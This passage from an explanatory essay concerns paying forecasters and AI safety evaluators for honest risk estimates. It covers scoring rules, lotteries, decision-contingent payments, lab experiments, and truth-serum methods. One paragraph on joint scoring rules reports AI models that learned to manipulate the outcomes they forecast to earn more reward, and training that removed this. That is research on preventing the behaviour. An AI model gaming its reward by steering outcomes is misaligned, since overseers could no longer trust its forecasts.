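*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty does not always win in the long run, contrary to the common view that it does because luck averages out over many questions. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, say 90% for one answer or the other, while her rivals know nothing and report 50% every time.

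If she honestly reports 90%, she beats her rivals only when more than 70% of the events go her way. If she cautiously reports 70%, she needs only more than 60%. With many events she will almost certainly win either way, but she wins with the cautious report whenever she would with the honest one, and in a few more cases. She accepts a lower average score in exchange for less variation. Adding more events doesn't remove this incentive.

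Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's reports or the outcomes very well. This is most plausible when the number of questions is moderate, because over a long contest the weaker forecaster falls behind and has a reason to gamble.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. This is because a forecaster can report infinitely many numbers, but such a contest has only a few possible results, so many different reports must do equally well.

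Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance of winning a lottery. It adapts a method from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, in which each forecaster's payment depends on the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

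where the score is the quadratic one, from 0 to 1. Her rivals' scores don't depend on her report, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest. If nine of the ten forecasters who believe 60% report it, the tenth has a 10% chance if she does too. If she reports 61%, her chance falls to 9.999%.

That difference is tiny, and it shrinks as more forecasters enter. In a contest of n people, a forecaster who believes p and reports r loses an average of (p − r)²/n of the prize. If ten people compete for $100, reporting 5% when she believes 10% costs her 2.5 cents on average, a tenth of what it costs under the quadratic payment. The lottery removes the incentive to lie that the contest itself creates, but it gives almost no protection against pressure from a client who wants a low number.

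It is also bad at finding the best forecaster. A perfect forecaster with ninety-nine hopeless rivals wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events required grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of contestants, so going from ten contestants to a hundred multiplies the events required by about twenty.

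Frongillo and colleagues offer an alternative in which the same change only doubles the number. It uses a technique from machine learning to make the choice of winner random enough that no single report can affect it much. Forecasters may then shade their reports slightly, but any report further than a set distance from their belief is a mistake, whatever the other forecasters do.

Both the separate lotteries and this alternative rely on the events being independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that real events are often correlated and studies that case. For example, faster AI progress would change the answers to many questions about AI together. Ten questions that all depend on the same development provide little more evidence about who is skilled than one question does.

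According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, no meaningful competition had used either of the random methods, perhaps because organisers don't want to tell the best-scoring forecaster that she lost a draw. Their own method, which has no lottery, uses the outcomes to find which combination of the other forecasters' predictions was most accurate, then scores each person by her distance from that combination. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens anyway. A forecaster who reported 6% would get a terrible Brier score, but she would do well under this method if the best combination of her peers' predictions was 4%. On real forecasting data, the method predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium if forecasters are scored against the true probabilities, but they found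 the incentives under their actual method too complicated to analyse directly.

### Reports that stop a release

In the cases discussed so far, everyone eventually learns the outcome whatever the forecasters report. But a safety evaluator's report may determine whether there is an outcome to learn. Suppose a developer cancels a release if the evaluator reports a risk of 20% or more. The developer pays her under the $100 quadratic rule once the outcome is known, so if the release is cancelled, her report is never scored.

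She believes the risk is 25%. If she reports this, the developer cancels the release and she earns nothing. If she reports 19%, she expects 100 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.06²), or about $81. The payment is meant to reward honesty, but it gives her a reason to understate the risk and help release a model she thinks is too dangerous, even though she has no other stake in the release and no wish to please the developer.

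The problem also arises when a decision-maker chooses between several options. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. An expert who will be paid for improving the forecast of the chosen option agrees about wind, but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind and pays her nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first noticed this problem, which undermined an earlier proposal to cancel the bets on options that weren't chosen.

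Reputation may push an evaluator the other way. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), advisers recommend less risk than they think best because visible failures make them look incompetent. If an evaluator clears a model and it causes harm, everyone can see her mistake, but if she blocks a harmless one, probably nobody will know. Her report could be too low or too high, depending on whether the money or the fear of blame matters more to her.

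### Paying for a report on something that may not happen

A simple fix for the release example is to pay the evaluator a flat fee of $84 whenever a release is cancelled. This is what an evaluator who believes exactly 20% would expect to earn from an honest report if the release went ahead. If she believes 25%, the fee is better than the $81 she would expect from reporting 19%. If she believes 10%, an honest report earns her $91 on average, so she has no reason to block the model to collect the fee.

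However, she now earns the same $84 for every report from 20% to 100%. The payment gives her a reason to be honest about whether the developer should stop, but if she believes the risk is 90%, she has no financial reason to report that rather than 25%. Chen and colleagues analyse the more general approach of paying one expert to recommend an action. They show that it can work for a wide range of goals, including getting the best average result. This approach suits a developer who only needs a yes or no, but a regulator who wants to compare the risks of several blocked models would need something else.

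Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can reward exact probabilities for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the developer releases a random 5% of the models that the evaluator rates at 20% or more, and multiplies the evaluator's payment for those models by twenty. Her expected payment for any report is then the same as if every model were released, so honesty is again her best choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how the same kind of adjustment works in a market with many forecasters.

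The drawback is that the developer must sometimes release a model that it believes is too dangerous. It could lower the chance of this to one in a thousand, but would then have to pay the evaluator up to $100,000 when such a release happened. A cautious evaluator might also dislike being paid so rarely. She must also believe that the developer would go through with the release. If she thinks it would quietly ignore the draw, she again faces a choice between $81 and nothing.

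Randomising is more reasonable when mistakes matter little, such as when a company decides which of two harmless chatbot features to try first. For dangerous decisions, it makes more sense to pay for predictions about something observable that doesn't depend on the decision, which is the approach of *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023). For example, a developer could have a second team attack every model in a closed test environment, whether or not it plans to release the model, and pay the evaluator for predicting the result. The developer can then always follow her advice. But her incentive is to be right about the test, which is useful only to the extent that the test predicts real harm.

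None of these payments deals with an evaluator who cares about the decision itself. If a cancelled release would cost her $5,000 in future work, the $84 fee won't persuade her to recommend cancelling. Craig Boutilier (2012) proposes compensating the expert for what she loses when the decision goes against her, so that the scoring rule still rewards honest reports. Here the developer would add $5,000 to her fee if the release were cancelled, provided it knew the figure. If a third party offers bribes, Wüthrich, York and Parkes show that a large enough budget for accuracy payments can prevent manipulation entirely by making the bribes too expensive.

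### Reports that change the outcome

Even if the release goes ahead, a warning may lead people to take precautions, so that the report changes the probability it describes. Suppose the risk is 30% if the evaluator reports zero, and falls by half a percentage point for every point she reports. A report of 20% would be accurate, because the risk would then be 20%. Under the $100 quadratic rule, her expected payment would be $84.

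She can raise her expected payment to about $85 by reporting 27.5%. The extra alarm lowers the risk to about 16%, so her report is about 11 points too high. But an event with a 16% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance, and this gain outweighs the penalty for the error. Her exaggeration makes people safer here. If alarm made the danger worse, perhaps by drawing attackers' attention to a weakness, she could be paid for increasing it.

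*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes to remove this incentive by making two forecasters compete, with each one's gain equal to the other's loss. Making the event easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains from it. If one exaggerates to change the outcome, the other can gain by reporting the risk that will actually result. This relies on the two being about equally well informed and not colluding. In a simple simulated environment, AI models trained to compete in this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes, even when the environment rewarded it. Models that had already learned to manipulate outcomes stopped faster and more completely under this training than when the experimenters only removed the reward for manipulation.

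## Laboratory experiments on money and honesty

The reward for honesty under a scoring rule is often small, and forecasters may not notice or understand it. In the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues, students who saw exactly how the payment worked gave almost twice as many false reports as students who did not.

### Showing people the payment rule

The experimenters recruited undergraduates in Pittsburgh, about sixty for each version of the experiment. Each student played ten rounds. In each round the screen gave the chance of the red urn, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and the student marked an estimate on a slider. The binarized scoring rule turned this report into a chance of winning $8. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the prize. The versions differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

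| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all odds | False reports, odds other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description in words of how the rule works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Full details, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% |

When given full details, 85% of students made at least one false report. Few of these reports were accidental slider errors. The average false report was off by about 17 percentage points, and the pattern held when the experimenters allowed for errors of up to five points.

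When the odds were even, about a quarter of reports were false, whether or not students had full details of the payments. At other odds, 28.3% of reports from students with the details erred towards 50%, compared with 5.8% from students who knew only that accuracy paid best.

The numbers on the screen may explain why. A student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she lowers her report to 70%, the chances become 91% and 51%. This lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents, because red is four times as likely as blue. But if she forgets that, giving up five points to gain fifteen looks attractive.

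Some students described this reasoning afterwards. One had noticed that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up, and seldom reported a number far from that. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, since students who took fewer risks in a separate test were no more likely to misreport.

The temptation should be greater for the rare events that safety evaluators report on. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance but reports 11% raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. Danz and colleagues tested no probabilities below 20%, but the pull was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%.

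The calculator worked out a student's overall chance of winning for any belief and any report. Students who had it still often made false reports, but these no longer leaned towards the middle. The experimenters compared the versions and estimated that, at uneven odds, about 38% of the false reports came from the task itself, 25% from trouble combining the two chances, and 37% from something else about the incentives. These shares are rough because the calculator's effect had only borderline statistical significance.

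Another group started without the details, but after each round they saw the chances of winning that their guesses had earned. Experience with the payment made them less truthful, and the share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as under the scoring rule. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, half the participants chose a more evenly balanced pair than the one with the best overall chance of winning. Since many people either couldn't find the best pair or didn't want it, the false reports in the main experiment need not reflect difficulty with stating a probability.

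Revealing the details of the incentives also increased false reports under two other methods. When the same experimenters tested the quadratic rule at uneven odds, 39.2% of reports were false with the details and 25.6% without. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found the same effect under the method in which a random draw decides between a bet on the event and a lottery ticket. Students in both of Sun's groups spent the same amount of time on the task, and Sun attributes the difference in false reports to misunderstanding.

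A pull towards the middle can hide real disagreement. In another experiment, Danz and colleagues had students in groups of four add numbers and then report the probability that they had come first in their group. Among students who didn't see the payment details, men's reports were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. Among students who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A developer who pays two safety teams under such a rule might be reassured by their similar estimates when their beliefs are far apart.

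### Was it the payment or the screen?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but a reanalysis can't show whether the result depends on one laboratory's students or software. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, hoped to collect new data by asking 140 people at a conference to predict the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part.

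The main challenge comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, in which the economists Healy and Kagel had students answer some questions alone and others in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number through an online chat, so the experimenters could read their reasoning. One group used the binarized rule and was given its full details. A second worked through a list of a hundred choices between a bet on the event and a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning. A third was told only that honesty paid best.

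On two easy questions, with correct answers of 60% and 50%, between 85% and 97% of the individuals in each group were right. Hiding the details gave no clear advantage. The chats contained little scheming. At some point, 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule and 3 of 61 under the list chose a number that differed from a belief one of them had stated. Most errors came on harder questions, and the economists attributed them to confusion. There was confusion on the easy questions too, as when one pair reported 55% for a fair coin as a compromise between a student who said 50% and another who insisted that heads was more likely.

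These easy questions were a weak test of the pull towards the middle, because 50% and 60% are at or near the middle. But the Pittsburgh students also gave false reports about a quarter of the time when the odds were exactly even, well above the rate in Ohio, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused the difference. Its slider made it hard to enter an exact number, and the changing payment figures may have distracted students from the stated odds.

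The slider cannot be the whole explanation, because all the Pittsburgh groups used it and only students who learned the detailed chances gave more false reports. The changing figures are a better explanation, although the group that saw its chances only after each round also became less truthful. Healy and Kagel ran another version online, with about a hundred people in each condition, and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. They ask people not to say that the Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate.

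Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment in the instructions, leaving the figures off the screen where participants answer, and telling participants that honesty maximises their expected earnings. The Pittsburgh evidence supports similar advice. The version there with a description in words came close to this approach, and its students did nearly as well as those who learned nothing about the rule.

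Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on withholding the details of the payment rule, because the payment itself then does little to encourage honesty. Only one of the sixty students who lacked the details asked to see them. A professional who forecasts under the same rule for a year would presumably study it more closely than a student does in an hour, and might start to misreport as the students with feedback did. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

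Danz and colleagues suggest instead asking only whether a probability is above some cutoff, or which of several ranges it falls in, because the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer can then be large and obvious. This could suit a developer who will stop a release if the probability reaches 20%, but it could also hide differences between small risks, as Anthropic's survey did.

### Paying for reports or simply asking

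If people often misunderstand the payment, unpaid reports may be just as good. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid reports with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. The unpaid reports were as accurate as the paid ones, and the probabilities people gave for an event and its opposite were just as likely to add up to 100%. But the paid reports better predicted people's own later actions.

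That last finding matters more for honesty than the accuracy result, because a report can be accurate by luck, but one that matches a person's later choices is probably closer to the belief she acts on. If so, payment brought reports closer to people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

Online experiments are less favourable to payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares unpaid reports with two paid methods, the binarized rule and a version of the bet-or-ticket method. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research blog, participants found both paid methods harder and slower, and neither improved average accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than in unpaid reports. Skill with numbers reduced errors under the bet-or-ticket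 method but not under the binarized rule.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Danz and colleagues cite several in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones, and Healy and Kagel note that people who aren't paid give noisier answers and fall back more often on defaults such as 50%. Among the paid methods, the binarized rule seems to improve on quadratic payments. Hossain and Okui found this when they introduced the rule, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) confirmed it in *Replication*, using a separate group of people for each method. The binarized rule can therefore be better than the quadratic one without being better than asking for honest reports without paying.

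These experiments all try to exclude outside stakes, but Armantier and Treich deliberately added them in experiments that accompany the theory described earlier. They varied the size of the payment, gave people a financial stake in the event, and let some of them take another action that could offset a bad outcome. They report complex distortions in the beliefs people reported, so a payer who knows that an evaluator has a stake still can't correct her reported probability with a simple rule.

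However, people do not always notice a chance to hedge. Blanco and colleagues (2010), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, paid people both for their choices in a game and for predicting other players' choices, so they could insure against losing the game by making a false prediction. Hedging was a minor problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. Many people hedged when the opportunity was obvious and worth a good deal. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer would probably notice such an opportunity more readily than a student in an experiment.

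Paying for reports can also change the behaviour the reports are about. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying people for their beliefs about an opponent changed how they played the game. The payment may have had this effect mainly by making them think harder about the opponent. Paying a safety team for predicting the result of its own tests might likewise change how it runs them.

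### A month's income for a right answer

Laboratory prizes are usually a few dollars, and economists have long suspected that people would reason better for larger ones. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions for a flat fee, then two more with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

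One of the tasks asked for a probability. In a standard version, 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer. A scan comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The student must give the chance that a woman with a positive scan has the disease. The answer is about 7.8%, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer and produce most of the positive results. People typically give a far higher number. Safety evaluators make the same kind of calculation when a test that sometimes raises false alarms flags a rare danger.

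With the small bonus, students spent about five minutes on problems like this, and 11% of their answers came within five points of the right one. With the large bonus, worth a month's income, they spent nearly seven and a half minutes and did no better. Changing how the problems were presented helped more than the large bonus. When Enke and colleagues restated them as numbers of women or drivers and added a diagram, about 25% of answers were right with the small bonus. The large bonus raised this by 7.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

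The other tasks did not involve probability reports. Across all of them, the large bonus increased the time students spent by about 40%, but it clearly improved answers only on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as one about the price of a bat and a ball. The share of correct answers on those questions rose from 38% to about 48%. Students could catch those mistakes by pausing to check, but more time did not help them see that a problem about cancer scans depends on the number of healthy women.

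Enke and colleagues showed 68 economists and Harvard students how people performed without a bonus, then asked them to predict the results with one. The forecasters thought the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. They correctly predicted that errors would persist, but overestimated how much the bonuses would help on every task.

The Nairobi experiment suggests that an evaluator may misread test results however much she earns. It doesn't show that paying her for ten more hours of testing is useless, because the students couldn't gather more evidence. They had all the facts on the screen and up to 100 minutes for the session.

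### Paying people to stop cheering for their side

Money seems to improve people's answers more when they know a better answer than the one they give. In American surveys, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Some of them may believe what they say, while others may just be supporting their party.

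In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock and colleagues (2015) paid some respondents for correct answers. Payments of ten cents to a dollar per question shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 60% in one experiment. When respondents could also earn a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the disagreement that remained under payment for correct answers alone therefore seems to have come from people guessing in their party's favour.

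In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked two nationally representative samples about the state of the economy. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference between the answers of the two parties' supporters, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer accurately. The message offered no money, so at least some respondents needed only a reminder that the researchers wanted facts rather than a show of support for their party.

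Both papers concern answers to factual questions, not probability reports. They also cannot prove that the paid answers were more honest. Some respondents may have given the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct while believing another, and people who take a survey at home can look up the answers.

The payments could be small because a survey respondent who admits that the deficit fell loses nothing with her party, where nobody will know. An evaluator's client, however, reads her report, and a dollar that outweighs the appeal of giving a partisan answer anonymously would not outweigh next year's contract. Paying something for "don't know" may still be useful with evaluators, since one who has no good basis for a number could then say so without losing the whole fee.

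### Honesty without a reward

Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards dishonesty. Under it, a person's chance of winning a prize is proportional to the probability she gave to whatever happened, as with the flawed payment at the start of the section on theory. A student who knows that the chance of a red jar is 60% has a 52% chance of winning if she says so and a 60% chance if she reports 100%. With an $8 prize, honesty costs her 64 cents on average, eight times what the Pittsburgh students lost by shading their reports from 80% to 70%.

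Almost none of the sixty students took the money. About 90% reported 60%, and only two reported 100%. When they answered in pairs, every pair reported 60%. These results are direct evidence about probability reports, and the economists interpret them as showing an apparent aversion to lying.

Inattention could produce the same result. The students saw the payment figures, but nobody told them which report would pay best, and most pairs never discussed it in their chats. Some did work it out. On another question, one student pointed out that reporting 100 gave a higher chance of money than the answer they both believed, and the partner agreed to report it. If most students didn't notice the reward for lying, we can infer little from their honesty about an evaluator who knows exactly what a low number is worth to her client.

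In die-rolling experiments, someone rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for a higher number, so the reward is hard to miss. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, and larger stakes made little difference.

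Some participants lied only a little, for example by reporting a five after rolling a two instead of claiming a six. The researchers compared many possible explanations with the data and found that people seem both to dislike lying and to want others to see them as honest. The desire to be seen as honest is a reputational incentive, and it can lead someone to avoid a true report that looks suspicious.

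Someone who rolls a two and reports a five knows she is lying, because she saw the die. But an evaluator who thinks the risk from an AI is roughly 5% to 15% can report 5% without feeling that she has lied. The dislike of lying may therefore do more to keep people honest about a test result, such as whether the model completed the attack, than about the probability they draw from it. The die-rolling studies can't settle this, because nobody in them had to turn a vague belief into a number.

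Organisations can try to encourage honesty by asking people to promise it. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money, reported their income, and paid tax on what they reported. Ten oaths increased the share of tax that people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best of them nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

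This again tested lying about a known fact immediately after the promise, whereas a safety evaluator would sign once and then write reports for months. Still, an oath costs almost nothing, and its effect varied with the wording, which is a reason to test a wording before adopting it.

### Whether small payments displace other motives

Payment might also weaken the wish to do a job well for its own sake. The best-known evidence is *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students a flat fee and fifty questions from an aptitude test. Students who received only the fee answered about 28 questions correctly. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, then worth about three cents, averaged 23. The average was almost 35 with one shekel per correct answer and 34 with three.

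Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the payment changed how students understood the situation. Without it, students were doing what they had agreed to do for the fee, but when offered a few cents per answer, they saw the test as badly paid piecework.

Two later experiments do not support a general rule that tiny payments reduce effort. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers who earned nothing for extra presses scored 1,521 points on average, while those who earned one cent per thousand points scored 1,883. Pressing keys is dull, however, so these workers may have had little enthusiasm for a tiny payment to reduce. In Nairobi, students spent almost exactly as long on questions with no bonus as on those with the $1.30 bonus, but they always answered the unpaid questions first, which makes the comparison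 less reliable.

These findings are all about effort. The Pittsburgh experiment comes closer to showing whether payment can displace honesty. Seeing the chances of winning may have led students to think about how to win $8 instead of simply telling the truth. But the students who gave fewer false reports were offered the same prize, so payment alone didn't displace their honesty. If anything did, it was being shown the chances of winning. An organisation that wants to pay evaluators for accuracy could test this by comparing three groups: one that receives no accuracy payment, one that receives it with a short explanation, and one that receives it and sees the full payment schedule.

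### From students to professionals

Experiments like these are best at isolating the effect of a single change, such as showing people a payment rule. The size of that effect may differ among people who forecast for a living.

Professionals are usually more experienced and better with numbers than students, but the experiments give only limited reason to think that this would protect them. In Pittsburgh, students who did well on a test of careful thinking gave as many false reports as the others when shown the full details, and improved only when they had the calculator. In Nairobi, the large bonus did no more for students with high grades or intelligence test scores than for other students. Both experiments tested students, so they provide little evidence about people with years of practice and feedback on real forecasts.

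Online samples cover a wider range of ages and occupations, and they are large enough to compare many versions of a payment or an oath. But participants may be rushing or doing something else at the same time, so a complicated rule could fail because they skimmed the instructions. A paid expert on a forecasting panel has more reason to read them.

The biggest difference is the outside stakes. The Pittsburgh students earned about $20 for 71 minutes, and no client or employer was waiting for their numbers. Such an experiment can show that people misunderstand a payment rule, but it can't show how far an evaluator would distort her report to keep her job. Armantier and Treich added a bonus for a particular answer, which reproduces the financial incentive but not the influence of colleagues or career concerns.

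Some experimenters have recruited professionals instead, again to study lying about a known fact. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) had employees of a large bank toss a coin ten times in private and offered them money for each winning toss they reported. Employees who had first answered questions about their everyday lives reported winning about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from honest reports, while those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58%. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and did not find the same effect, so a result from one group of professionals may not carry over to another.

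## Paying for answers that no event will check

Paying for accuracy works only if someone learns what happened, and many questions about AI risk resolve too late for that. Suppose the evaluator forecasts whether AI will cause a certain disaster by 2050, under the quadratic payment of up to $100. Reporting 5% when she believes 10% costs her 25 cents on average, but she won't lose the money until 2050. At 5% interest, that loss is worth about 8 cents today.

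Other questions never resolve, such as how much a safety rule would lower the risk. Asking forecasters how high the risk will be if the rule passes, and how high if it doesn't, may not reveal the rule's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who expects governments to impose mandates when deaths are high may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

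Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payments that compare people's answers with one another instead of with an outcome.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer then earns

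ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of a panel answer yes and the average prediction was 20%, yes earns ln(1.5), or about 0.41. No earns ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people expected, even if most people disagree with them. People also earn a logarithmic score for the accuracy of their predictions.

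This encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose a panel must say whether the risk from a model is above 10%. Before considering their own views, the panellists think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of the panel would say yes. A panellist who believes the answer is yes treats her own belief as evidence for the higher figure. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, she raises the chance of that figure from 50% to 80% and predicts that 34% of the panel will say yes. A panellist who believes the answer is no predicts 22%.

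If 40% say yes, the average prediction is about 26%, so a yes answer earns 0.42. If only 10% say yes, it loses 0.83. Weighing the two cases, the first panellist expects to gain 0.17 by answering yes and to lose 0.12 by answering no. She does better by being honest even though she knows she is in the minority. The second panellist expects to gain 0.02 by answering no and to lose 0.33 by answering yes.

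The argument assumes that everyone else is honest, that the panel is large, and that people who hold the same opinion make the same predictions. The last assumption is doubtful. Weaver and Prelec (2013) acknowledge in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. In place of that assumption, *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) assumes that people start with the same beliefs and update them in a restricted way, which it describes as more realistic for uses such as prediction polls.

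Honesty also isn't the only stable outcome. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, some dishonest equilibria pay at least as well. Prelec proved that people earn more for their answers, on average, when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium, a result restated in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). But their total also includes the score for predictions. If the two parts have equal weight, totals always average zero, so an honest panel earns no more than one whose members all say no and predict that everyone will.

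### Does the serum make people more honest?

To test the serum, researchers need questions on which they can detect lies. Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. They ran the first experiment with 133 people in university laboratories and the second online with 117 students. Some participants earned 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to know. Some could earn money from the serum, which the instructions described as a scoring method that rewards honesty.

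| What people could earn money for | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither honesty nor claiming items | 20% | 24% |
| Claiming items | 42% | 55% |
| The serum's score | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

People under the serum recognised about as many real items as the group that had neither incentive, so they weren't simply answering no more often. In another experiment, 70 people all earned 15 cents per claimed item. Those who signed an oath to tell the truth still claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those under the serum.

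Perhaps people were responding to the announcement that a formula could reward honesty, rather than to the formula itself. Weaver and Prelec therefore gave 27 people the payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. These participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. However, their payments came from scores recorded in the previous experiment, in which most people had been honest. If exaggeration is common enough in a group, the formula can reward it. When Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to people who earned money only for claiming items, claiming invented items scored higher than not claiming them.

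*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger online test. Nearly 4,000 people were asked to toss a coin five times and were paid a cent for every head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% in the group under the serum, where the top-scoring third earned an extra 50 cents. In a similar experiment with dice, the serum again reduced lying but did not eliminate it. Showing people the scores attached to each answer made no significant difference, so most of the effect may have come from telling people about the serum.

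Researchers also tried the serum on questions that professionals might not want to answer truthfully. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes a survey in which more than 2,000 psychologists said whether they had ever engaged in practices such as dropping inconvenient data. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't pay people for their scores, but they promised larger donations to charity for more truthful answers. Under the serum, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% in the control group. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but this could have been chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, admissions clearly increased for only two of the ten practices.

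These results are encouraging for questions about what people have done or know. The evidence is weaker for opinions, which are closer to judgements about AI risk. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in Britain seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture is permissible. In an earlier experiment, the serum had changed answers to four of them. This time it made no significant difference to any, although a small effect remains possible. Weaver and Prelec found that the serum brought hypothetical votes on a $4 donation close to votes involving real money. But *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes another experiment on hypothetical spending in which the serum removed exaggeration for only one of the goods tested.

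An organisation could adapt the serum to probabilities by offering ranges such as "under 1%" and "1% to 10%" as answers. But the method would need a large panel, and few organisations have many people who know a particular AI model well.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction can work with two people. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose two evaluators test the same model separately. As in the earlier example on reputation, each test is right three times in four, and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The second evaluator then has a 37.5% chance of getting a positive result if the first result is positive, and a 26.8% chance if it is negative.

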